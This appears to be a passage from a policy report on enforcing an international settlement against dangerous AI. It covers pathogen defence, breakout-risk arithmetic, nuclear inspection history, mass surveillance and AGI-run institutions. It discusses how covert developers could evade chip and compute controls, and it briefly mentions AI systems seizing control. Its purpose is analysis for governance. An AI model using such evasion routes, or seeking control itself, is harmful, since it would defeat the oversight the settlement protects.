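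### Engineered pathogens: a case where it may not

Garfinkel and Dafoe's pattern holds only if the defender can cover nearly every point of attack. They doubt this is possible in missile defence. Such coverage would also be hard against engineered diseases if defenders had to prepare a treatment for each one, because there are so many possible pathogens. Pilz and colleagues warn that even a very capable model for predicting protein structures might not easily find a cure for a toxic agent that a somewhat weaker model had helped create.

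The attacker also has a time advantage. If an outbreak started with 100 infected people and kept doubling every five days, about 100 million people would have caught the disease after 100 days. An AI system might design a vaccine on the first day, but people would still have to test, manufacture and deliver it. Better models can speed up those steps only so far, because the people running a trial have to wait to see how human bodies respond.

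Defenders do better with measures that work against many diseases at once. If each infected person infects R others on average, an outbreak shrinks once precautions prevent more than this share of infections:

1 − 1/R

If R is 3, the share is two thirds, and if R is 10, it is 90%. Respirators, clean indoor air and isolation can all contribute, and none of them requires identifying the pathogen first. There are far fewer routes of transmission than diseases, so defenders could come close to covering all the routes. Early detection also helps. In the example, noticing the outbreak at 100 cases instead of 10,000 gains 33 days.

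These measures cost much more than an attack. At an assumed price of $50 each, reusable respirators for eight billion people would cost $400 billion, more than 6,000 times the cost of buying the chips DeepSeek used for V3. The world's governments could afford that, particularly if they spread the cost over many years. They could therefore defend against an attack even if it cost far less than the defence, as long as they paid for the defence before the attack.

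An attacker also has to make the pathogen. Pilz and colleagues recommend controls on laboratory equipment and screening of orders for synthetic DNA, so that knowledge alone is not enough to cause harm. Aum Shinrikyo's failures suggest practical obstacles can defeat even a rich group. But a capable AI system could give such a group better advice, and laboratory work may become easier to automate over decades. Several pathogens released at once, or one that spread for weeks before causing symptoms, would put much more strain on these defences.

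### Using the lag to prepare

Some people would put most of the effort into preparing for dangerous AI rather than trying to stop it from spreading. In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) define adaptation as reducing the expected harm from a given AI capability once it has spread to a given extent. They recommend it as a complement to controls on development, which become less feasible as the number of developers grows and impede beneficial uses as well as harmful ones.

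In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the policy researcher Helen Toner calls the time between a capability's first appearance and its wide availability an "adaptation buffer", which is much the same as the critical period that Heim and Pilz describe. She distinguishes rules aimed at the most advanced systems, which will always need large clusters, from rules aimed at a fixed capability, such as helping a novice attack a power grid. A fixed capability keeps getting cheaper, so a rule against it has to cover more and more people. She compares this to a world in which a nuclear weapon needs less and less uranium, until the traces found naturally in soil are enough to make every large landowner a suspect.

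The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI risks require extraordinary government intervention* adds that nuclear controls took decades of diplomacy and sometimes military confrontation, even with enriched uranium as a physical bottleneck.

Toner would use the buffer to help operators of critical infrastructure rework their security, and to build the best models' abilities into defensive software before attackers have similar models. For biology, she suggests stockpiles of protective equipment, better disease monitoring, broad-spectrum antiviral drugs and factories that can quickly increase vaccine production. She offers these as examples, not expert recommendations. She also supports temporarily delaying the spread of a capability to lengthen the buffer.

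Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, makes a broader case in *My techno-optimism*. He thinks delaying technology is usually very harmful but that AI calls for unusual care. He proposes defensive acceleration, or "d/acc", which means speeding up technologies that protect people ahead of those that help attackers. The "d" can also stand for decentralisation or differential. Decentralised defences would suit a plural order best, but they would also be useful under a single authority. Clean air in a school, for example, protects the pupils even if the authority makes a mistake or falls under a faction's control.

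The lag determines how much preparation is possible. It is short among developers who work openly. DeepSeek came close to OpenAI's o1 within months. Toner says that a task that once needed a world-class cluster can often run on a high-end gaming chip a couple of years later. Puri measured a tenfold yearly fall in the model size needed to reach a given benchmark score. At that rate, a model a hundredth of the size can match the original's scores after two years. But these comparisons are about running a finished model and matching its scores, which is easier than training an equally dangerous one in secret.

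A covert developer could take longer because it lacked chips, staff and a stronger model to learn from, or it could take almost no time if it stole the weights. It could also skip safety tests. A specialised biology system might need so little compute that the authority would have no lead.

Even if the lag were long, defenders could not use all of it, because testers would first have to recognise the danger. Suppose the authority is 3.4 years ahead, testers take six months to recognise that a new capability is dangerous, and hospitals and power companies then need three years to replace vulnerable equipment. They would finish about five weeks too late. Pilz and colleagues warn that without rigorous testing, developers may discover some dangerous capabilities only after a model is widely available.

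Toner accepts that preparation might fail, because a new technique could suddenly make models people already have much better at hacking, or several threats could arrive together. She also says her argument does not cover an AI system that tries to take control for itself, because societies have no experience of adapting to machines more capable than people. Adaptation is therefore an unproven defence against the scenario that most worries MIRI.

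### Freeze the frontier or keep advancing?

A settlement that relies on defence has to decide whether to keep improving its own AI. If it stops, small actors gradually catch up. If it continues, it stays ahead, but every new capability eventually becomes cheap enough for small actors to build too.

The table uses the crossing-time formula to compare the two policies. It assumes that the authority trains with 10^27 FLOP today and that the hidden cluster can perform 4 × 10^23 FLOP over two years. The last column shows how long after year ten the cluster would take to match the authority's best year-ten system.

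| Policy | Yearly fall in compute needed | Cluster reaches today's frontier | Authority's lead in year ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeze, but outside research continues | 3x | 7.1 years | None |
| Freeze, with research slowed | 1.5x | 19 years | 9 years |
| Advance with the same training compute | 3x | 7.1 years | 7.1 years |
| Advance, doubling training compute yearly | 3x | 7.1 years | 13 years |

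Freezing while outside research continues is the worst of these choices, because the authority gives up its lead and gains only seven years. Pilz and colleagues similarly argue that a coordinated pause by leading developers is likely to work only while few actors can build the dangerous systems, and that the number of actors who can will grow as the pause continues.

A freeze that also slows research is more attractive because the hidden cluster still could not match today's frontier after ten years. Under the policy of advancing with the same compute, the cluster could by then train a system as capable as the best one the authority had in about year three. The authority would be 7.1 years ahead, but the rogue system would be more dangerous than anything that exists today.

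Which policy is safer therefore depends partly on the kind of attack, and a settlement faces both software attacks and pathogens at once. In software, staying ahead is valuable because the stronger side can find most of the flaws first. With pathogens, the danger depends more on what the attacker can make than on how far ahead the defender is, so preventing new capabilities may protect people better than a longer lead.

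It could try to separate them by freezing general-purpose systems while continuing to improve vaccines, air filters and tools that check software. That would be close to Buterin's proposal, and much of this work does not require a more capable general model. The separation would be imperfect, since a program that finds flaws for defenders can also find them for attackers. The authority would have to guard such tools as closely as its models, yet let thousands of hospitals and companies benefit from their results.

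If the authority advanced in secret, its methods could leak and speed up everyone else, and a thief could steal the new system. Rival powers might not believe that the system was meant only for defence. If it proved uncontrollable, the attempt to stay ahead of rogue developers would have created the danger that the settlement was meant to prevent.

A freeze would at least give governments time to strengthen their defences by installing better equipment and training staff while the frontier stood still. They would need to do this early. In the example with research slowed to 1.5x, a government that spent the first fifteen years arguing about the cost would have about four years left before the hidden cluster could begin a training run at today's frontier.

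## How long could enforcement last?

Governments need years to strengthen hospitals and power grids, and the controls on chips and research have to hold throughout. In a settlement with no planned end, they have to hold indefinitely. Suppose the chance of a breakout is p in every year. The probability of getting through t years without one is:

(1 − p)^t

If the risk of a breakout is 1% a year, a settlement has a 37% chance of lasting a century without one. If the risk is 0.1% a year, the chance is 90% over a century and 37% over a thousand years. Any constant risk, however small, eventually leads to a breakout.

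The outlook is much better if the risk keeps falling. When the yearly risk starts at r and halves every H years, the probability that a breakout never happens is about:

e^(−r × H / ln 2)

A risk that starts at 1% and halves every ten years therefore leaves an 87% chance that there is never a breakout.

| Yearly risk of a breakout | None in 20 years | None in 100 years | None in 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
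| 1%, constant | 82% | 37% | Under 0.01% |
| 0.1%, constant | 98% | 90% | 37% |
| 1%, halving every 10 years | 90% | 87% | 87% |
| 1%, halving every 50 years | 84% | 58% | 49% |
| 1%, doubling every 50 years | 79% | 11% | Almost zero |

A permanent settlement needs a risk that is low and keeps falling over time. A temporary settlement can tolerate much more risk, since even in the worst row of the table it has a 79% chance of lasting twenty years.

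The yearly risk of a successful breakout is roughly the number of groups capable of one, times the chance that each group tries in a given year, times the chance that an attempt succeeds. If there are 100 capable groups, each with a 1% chance of trying, and each attempt has a 1% chance of succeeding, the yearly risk is about 1%. When the compute requirement falls, more groups become capable, so the settlement has to deter or catch a larger share of them to keep the risk constant.

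### Eighty years of nuclear control

Governments have been trying to stop the spread of nuclear weapons for about eighty years. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, most countries have promised not to build them, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects their nuclear sites. Since 1970, India, Pakistan, South Africa and North Korea have built nuclear weapons, an average of one country every 14 years. At that rate, the chance of going twenty years without another would be about 24%.

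None of the four countries acquired its nuclear weapons as a member of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. India and Pakistan never joined, South Africa joined after dismantling its bombs, and North Korea announced its withdrawal before its first test. A post-AGI settlement would have the same trouble with countries that stayed out. A failure might also be harder to survive, because other governments can deter a state that has a few bombs but may be unable to deter a forbidden AI system or the person who built it.

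The record is better for small actors, since no private group is known to have built a nuclear weapon. However, eighty years is too short to show that the risk is very low. If the chance were 1% per year, there would still be a 45% chance of no private group building one in that time.

### How the centrifuge shrank the bomb factory

Enriching uranium, the main technical barrier to a bomb, has also become much easier. Natural uranium contains only 0.7% uranium-235, the isotope that weapons need, so a bomb-maker has to raise that share. *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (Kemp, 2014) argues that nearly every state can now build basic gas centrifuges, which do this, without foreign help or materials that export controls could block.

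In a lecture at MIT, where he teaches nuclear engineering, Kemp compared the centrifuge with the method the United States used in the 1940s. The K-25 plant in Tennessee pushed uranium gas through porous membranes, which lighter molecules cross slightly more often than heavier ones. Each pass changes the mixture so little that a plant of this type needs about 1,000 stages in a row to make bomb material. K-25 covered 44 acres, employed 12,000 people and used three times as much electricity as Detroit. It could make enough material for about 20 bombs a year.

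A centrifuge spins the gas in a tube whose wall moves at up to a kilometre per second. The heavier molecules collect near the wall, and a circulating flow along the tube multiplies the effect, so a hundred stages or fewer are enough. Kemp estimates that about 2,500 centrifuges could match K-25's output in a building the size of a school gymnasium, about a seventy-seventh of K-25's floor area. *Progress in uranium enrichment for weapons* (Milan, 2025) quotes his figures for a smaller plant that makes enough uranium for one bomb a year. It would fit in a school cafeteria and run on a single diesel generator, and it might have cost as little as $20 million in 2014.

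Such a plant is also much harder to find. It uses about 160 watts per square metre, roughly as much as a restaurant, while the older plants used about 10,000. Its pipes run below atmospheric pressure, so a leak lets air in and releases hardly any uranium for a sensor to detect. Like a small data centre, the building looks ordinary from outside.

The change from K-25 to the centrifuge took about two decades. If the compute needed for a dangerous AI system fell 3x a year, it would shrink by the same factor of 77 in about four years. Floor area and training compute are different quantities, but the comparison suggests that an AI settlement might have much less time to adapt its inspections.

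Building a centrifuge doesn't take a large team either. According to Kemp, countries that tried needed about two years on average to develop a machine good enough for a bomb programme. The slowest programme, in Australia, took about six years and never employed more than six people, none of whom had worked on enrichment before. Nextgov's *Expert* (2014) reports his finding that 14 countries acquired centrifuges with so few resources that many or most developing countries could now do the same. The technology had hardly changed, but the countries' engineering had improved. A ban on AI research could stop working in the same way, because people outside the settlement would keep getting better at using the methods they already had.

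### How long secret programmes stayed secret

The table gives the dates for four of the best-known cases. South Africa used a different enrichment method, but its programme shows how long a state can conceal finished weapons.

| Programme | Began | Exposed | Lag | How outsiders found out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq's centrifuges | 1987 | 1991 | 4 years | Inspections after the Gulf War |
| South Africa's weapons | 1974 | 1993 | 19 years | The government announced that it had dismantled them |
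| The Khan network's sales | 1987 | 2003 to 2004 | About 17 years | A seized shipment, then a confession |
| Iran's centrifuges | 1985 | About 1991 to US intelligence, 2002 in public | 6 and 17 years | Surveillance of known individuals, then an opposition group |

Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, copied centrifuge designs in the 1970s while working for Urenco, a European enrichment company. He used them to help Pakistan build its bomb and then sold the technology abroad. Sierra Club's *Dangerous Liaisons* reports that he confessed to supplying North Korea, Libya and Iran. His case closely parallels the theft of an AI training method, because one insider took the designs and every customer could then skip years of research.

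Other programmes also stayed hidden for many years. Kemp gives lags of 16 years for Libya, about 21 for China, 26 for North Korea and 34 for the Soviet Union. The Soviet lag is surprising because American intelligence watched that nuclear programme more closely than any other. Many analysts had assumed that the Soviets still enriched uranium the way Americans did. Settlement inspectors could make a similar mistake if they looked only for the large clusters that today's methods require.

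These figures include only programmes that somebody eventually discovered, so the typical lag could be longer. But foreign governments suspected some of these programmes well before they had proof. A Soviet satellite found a South African test site in 1977, for example. Learning about a programme also does not stop it. American intelligence knew of Iran's centrifuge work for about a decade before the public did, and the work continued throughout.

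### What nuclear inspectors caught and missed

Mauricio Baker's *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* finds that the strongest inspection system for each type of nuclear treaty has had no known major failure. As far as anyone knows, no state has tried to divert a significant quantity of nuclear material from a site under standard IAEA safeguards. But Iraq, Iran, Libya and Syria all built secret facilities, which the standard inspections missed because they covered only what a state had declared. Iraq did some of its secret work in buildings next to the ones inspectors visited.

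Governments had accepted this gap when they negotiated the system. Some expected intelligence agencies to find any secret plant, or thought few countries could build one. Wider search powers were also politically unacceptable at the time. After the discovery in Iraq, the IAEA drew up a stronger agreement, the Additional Protocol, which lets inspectors visit many more places at 24 hours' notice.

Baker knows of only one state, Iran, that pursued weapons while this stronger agreement applied to it, and inspectors detected undeclared activity there. That is encouraging, but only a single case. The IAEA still relies on tips from national intelligence agencies to know where to look. For 2021, it had not finished checking for undeclared nuclear activity in 60 of the 132 states with both kinds of agreement.

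Baker's lesson for AI is cautiously optimistic. He thinks that, with two preparations, treaties covering training on thousands of specialised chips would pose difficulties comparable to those that nuclear inspectors have overcome. Governments would need affordable ways to check chips without exposing their owners' secrets. They would also need to set up a limited inspection system early and give it powers they could extend quickly. Nuclear inspections grew in this way, covering only research reactors at first, then all declared sites, and finally undeclared ones.

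This is good advice, but the largest extension came only after Iraq had nearly built a bomb. Under an AI settlement, the first disaster might come without a near miss before it. The optimism is also about industrial-scale training, so it offers little reassurance about a cluster of a few dozen chips.

### Where the nuclear comparison fails

A bomb uses up its fissile material, which is scarce and hard to make. The IAEA assumes that a first weapon takes about 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, and a state that wants a second bomb has to produce the same amount again. Model weights cost almost nothing to copy, so a single breakout could supply everyone with the hardware to run the system. Inspectors can also detect missing uranium by weighing the stock, but they can't detect a copied model this way because the original is still there.

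Malo Bourgon, the chief executive of MIRI, mentions two more differences in Clearer Thinking's *Could an international agreement protect us from dangerous AI?* (2026). The destruction of two cities showed everyone what nuclear weapons do, whereas no comparable event has shown the danger of superintelligence. Nuclear technology also offered few economic benefits apart from power, while AI offers enormous ones, so a ban on AI would have more opponents.

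Bourgon thinks it is probably easier to stop somebody from building a very large data centre than from enriching uranium, because so few companies can make advanced chips. But that advantage shrinks as smaller clusters and older hardware become sufficient to build dangerous AI.

Motives may also matter more than technology. In MIT News' *3 Questions* interview, Kemp explains that most countries that developed centrifuges never built nuclear weapons. They valued their trade and alliances, and many accepted that responsible countries do without such weapons. He would therefore put more effort into reducing the threats that make states want a bomb, and into strengthening the stigma against having one.

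That approach is less promising against small actors. A wealthy individual has no alliances to lose, and one person who doesn't share the norm is enough to break it. Bourgon is more hopeful about taboos. He says tens of thousands of scientists could edit human embryos on their own, but they rarely try because they would lose their funding and their colleagues' respect.

Suppose 10,000 people could each build a catastrophic AI system alone, and every attempt succeeded. To keep the yearly risk at 1%, such a taboo would have to hold each person's chance of trying in a given year to one in a million. The taboo on embryo editing has failed at least once. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of gene-edited twins.

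### Bostrom's vulnerable world

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom considers what a civilisation should do if it cannot tolerate even one person in a million misusing a technology. He compares inventing technologies to drawing balls from an urn. So far people have drawn white balls, which are beneficial, and grey ones, which have mixed effects. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

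Bostrom's hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, people will at some point gain capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless they leave what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals from doing things that almost everyone condemns, the world cannot reliably solve global coordination problems, and people's motives vary so much that some would cause destruction even if they suffered greatly for it. He defines devastation as something at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over ten years.

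In his main illustration, "easy nukes", physicists discover a way to set off a nuclear explosion with glass, metal and a battery. Real bombs need fissile material, but nobody could have known that before doing the physics. A dangerous AI system that anyone could train on a home computer would be a black ball of the same kind.

Bostrom argues that stabilising such a world would take far more effective preventive policing and stronger global governance. He illustrates the policing with a "high-tech panopticon", in which everyone wears a device with cameras and microphones. AI software analyses the recordings and alerts a human officer to anything suspicious. He estimates that monitoring everybody would take less than 1% of world output if the cost fell to about $140 per person per year. For eight billion people, that comes to $1.1 trillion a year. He presents this as a way to think through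 the problem, and does not claim that the hypothesis is true or that governments should build the system now.

Cameras would be a poor way to catch a rogue developer. They could reveal somebody assembling a cluster, but starting a forbidden training run takes only a few commands and looks like ordinary office work. Enforcers would need to know what the computers were doing, so controls on the chips would be more useful and less intrusive than having everyone wear a chest camera.

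The system would also make mistakes. If it wrongly flagged one person in a million each day, officers would have to handle 8,000 false alarms a day, or almost three million a year. Some innocent people would probably face raids or arrest, and officers who rarely saw a real threat might stop taking alarms seriously.

Abuse is a more serious objection. A government could use the recordings to blackmail opponents or track down journalists' sources. It could also become almost impossible to remove, because its critics would have no private place to organise. Bostrom acknowledges that such a system would create a risk of despotism even if its builders did not intend it. A faction that wanted to seize power would find most of the tools it needed already in place.

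The risk of tyranny from surveillance can offset the reduction in breakout risk. Suppose surveillance cut the chance of a breakout from 1% to 0.1% a year but added a 0.9% yearly chance of permanent tyranny. The chance of avoiding both for a century would be 37%, the same as the chance of avoiding a breakout without surveillance. Nobody has a reliable estimate of the added risk of tyranny, so claims that mass surveillance would make the world safer overall are little more than guesses.

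### Could AGI keep an institution stable?

Even a very powerful institution normally changes over time, because its leaders die and their successors want different things. *AGI and Lock-In* (2022), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, argues that AGI could remove this source of change. The paper concludes that an institution run by AGI systems could, with high probability, competently pursue almost any set of goals for millions of years, and plausibly for trillions.

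The argument starts from the fact that computers can copy information exactly. An institution could store a detailed description of its goals in many places, or store entire AI systems that understood and shared those goals. It could then compare a working system with the stored copies and restore the original if the system had begun to drift from those goals. For new questions, it could restart an old copy and ask what the founders would have wanted.

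An institution can help protect its founding rules from corruption by keeping several copies. Suppose it keeps three, each with a 1% chance of becoming corrupted in a given year, and compares them annually, repairing any copy that disagrees with the other two. The chance that a majority is corrupted in the same year is about 0.03%. With five copies, it is about 0.001%. The institution can make this particular risk as small as it likes by adding more copies.

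The calculation assumes that the copies fail independently, so it doesn't cover a flaw that they all share, such as a goal that the developers specified badly. The argument therefore requires AGI systems that pursue the intended goals, which nobody yet knows how to guarantee for systems more capable than people. The institution would also need enough power to defeat any rival. Finnveden and his co-authors discuss a case in which most of the world's economic and military powers agree to create it and give it the means to defend itself. They claim that such an institution is technically feasible, not that anyone will or should build one.

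Such an institution would solve the problem of inspectors growing bored or governments losing interest in a post-AGI settlement. It would still have to find hidden clusters, and its persistence would not make one in a small building easier to recognise. But it could keep improving its methods, so the yearly risk might fall over time.

It would preserve mistakes just as well. If its founders set the compute threshold too low, or excluded a country unfairly, later generations might have no way to correct them. The founders could allow for amendments, but any process that lets people change the rules also gives a faction a way to weaken them. As a compromise, they could fix a few aims permanently, such as preventing a catastrophic breakout, and leave thresholds and inspection methods open to revision, though somebody would still have to decide what counts as catastrophic.

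### Three long-run strategies

The first option is for governments to freeze both hardware and research by stopping the production of faster chips and banning work that lowers the compute requirement. If this succeeded completely, the number of capable groups would hardly grow, so the yearly risk might stay constant. It would be unlikely to fall and, judging by the history of the centrifuge, might slowly rise as general engineering improved.

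Optimists think a freeze could last a century or more. But Bourgon, whose organisation drafted the most detailed plan for one, says such an agreement is not "the type of thing that works for 50 years", because somebody could discover a far more efficient method through theory or through experiments too small to detect.

A freeze would also become less popular as people thought about the medicines and wealth they were giving up. Barnett expects AI companies to lobby against restraint and society to grow more dependent on AI, so limits would seem more disruptive. Support could weaken even if the freeze worked, because voters would never see the disaster it had prevented. Barnett warns that a war between the United States and China would make even basic diplomacy infeasible, and each side would be tempted to restart development for a military advantage.

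A second strategy is to replace the world's processors with verifiable ones, which run only approved code or can prove what they have been computing. Bourgon says current chips already have most of the features needed for expiring licences, and that the hard part is making a chip its owner cannot tamper with. Game consoles and many phones already accept only approved software, as optimists point out, but no law requires people to own them, and people who want an unrestricted computer can still buy one.

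Allowing factories to make only verifiable machines could reduce the risk over time. Suppose the world had a billion unrestricted machines powerful enough to matter, and 15% of them went out of use every year. About 39 million would remain after twenty years and fewer than eight million after thirty. If the yearly risk fell in proportion to the number of machines, it would halve about every 4.3 years. However, better algorithms would make each remaining machine more dangerous. If algorithms improved 3x a year, the added danger would far outweigh the benefit of having fewer machines, so research would still need to be strictly restricted while the old machines wore out.

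Licensing is politically vulnerable because somebody has to control the licences. A government that could block dangerous training could also block encryption or a newspaper, and officials would be under pressure to keep adding forbidden uses. People who distrusted them would keep old machines running or buy smuggled ones. If relations between the major powers broke down, each bloc might make its own chips and refuse to let the other check them.

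A third approach is to use the settlement as a temporary measure while people build defences and learn how to control advanced AI. Bourgon prefers this approach, hoping that an agreement might hold back frontier AI development for something like 10 or 20 years. He thinks it very unlikely that anyone can prevent superintelligence forever. Over such a short period, the settlement could probably last even if its annual risk of failure never fell. With a constant risk of 1% a year, it has an 82% chance of lasting 20 years, and with 2% a year, a 67% chance.

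Those odds cover only reaching the deadline without a breakout. Governments would then need defences that worked against whatever people could build once the limits ended. They have a reasonable idea of which defences to prepare against engineered diseases, but nobody knows whether twenty years is enough to make a superintelligence safe. If the work took forty years, with a 1% risk of a breakout each year, the chance of avoiding one would drop to 67%.

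Politicians would also be tempted to waste the time. They would have to pay for better ventilation or safer software immediately, while the benefits might come under a different government. Each country could hope that others would pay for the research. As the deadline approached, companies would press to end the controls early, whether or not the defences were ready. The officials who ran the controls might press equally hard to keep them, and a temporary measure could become permanent without anyone planning it.

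| Strategy | Yearly risk if it works | Main requirement | Political cause of decay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeze hardware and research | Constant, or rising slowly | Nearly all research stops | People resent the lost benefits, and rivals want an advantage |
| Replace the world's processors | Falls as old machines wear out | Tamper-resistant chips and slow algorithmic progress | Officials abuse the licences, or rival blocs stop cooperating |
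| Buy time for defences | May stay constant for a decade or two | Defences are ready when the limits end | Governments delay the work, and companies demand an early end |

Barnett rates company influence, weak enforcement and a refusal to accept inspections as reversible forms of this decay, but considers dependence on AI and a major change in the balance of power difficult to reverse. He also warns that no clear signs mark the point of no return, so a government could lose the ability to restore the controls before it noticed.

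A settlement could combine the strategies by freezing development for twenty years and replacing processors during the freeze, but the replacement would have to start almost immediately. If governments spent the first fifteen years negotiating over who would hold the licence keys, 44% of the unrestricted machines would still be in use when the agreement expired.
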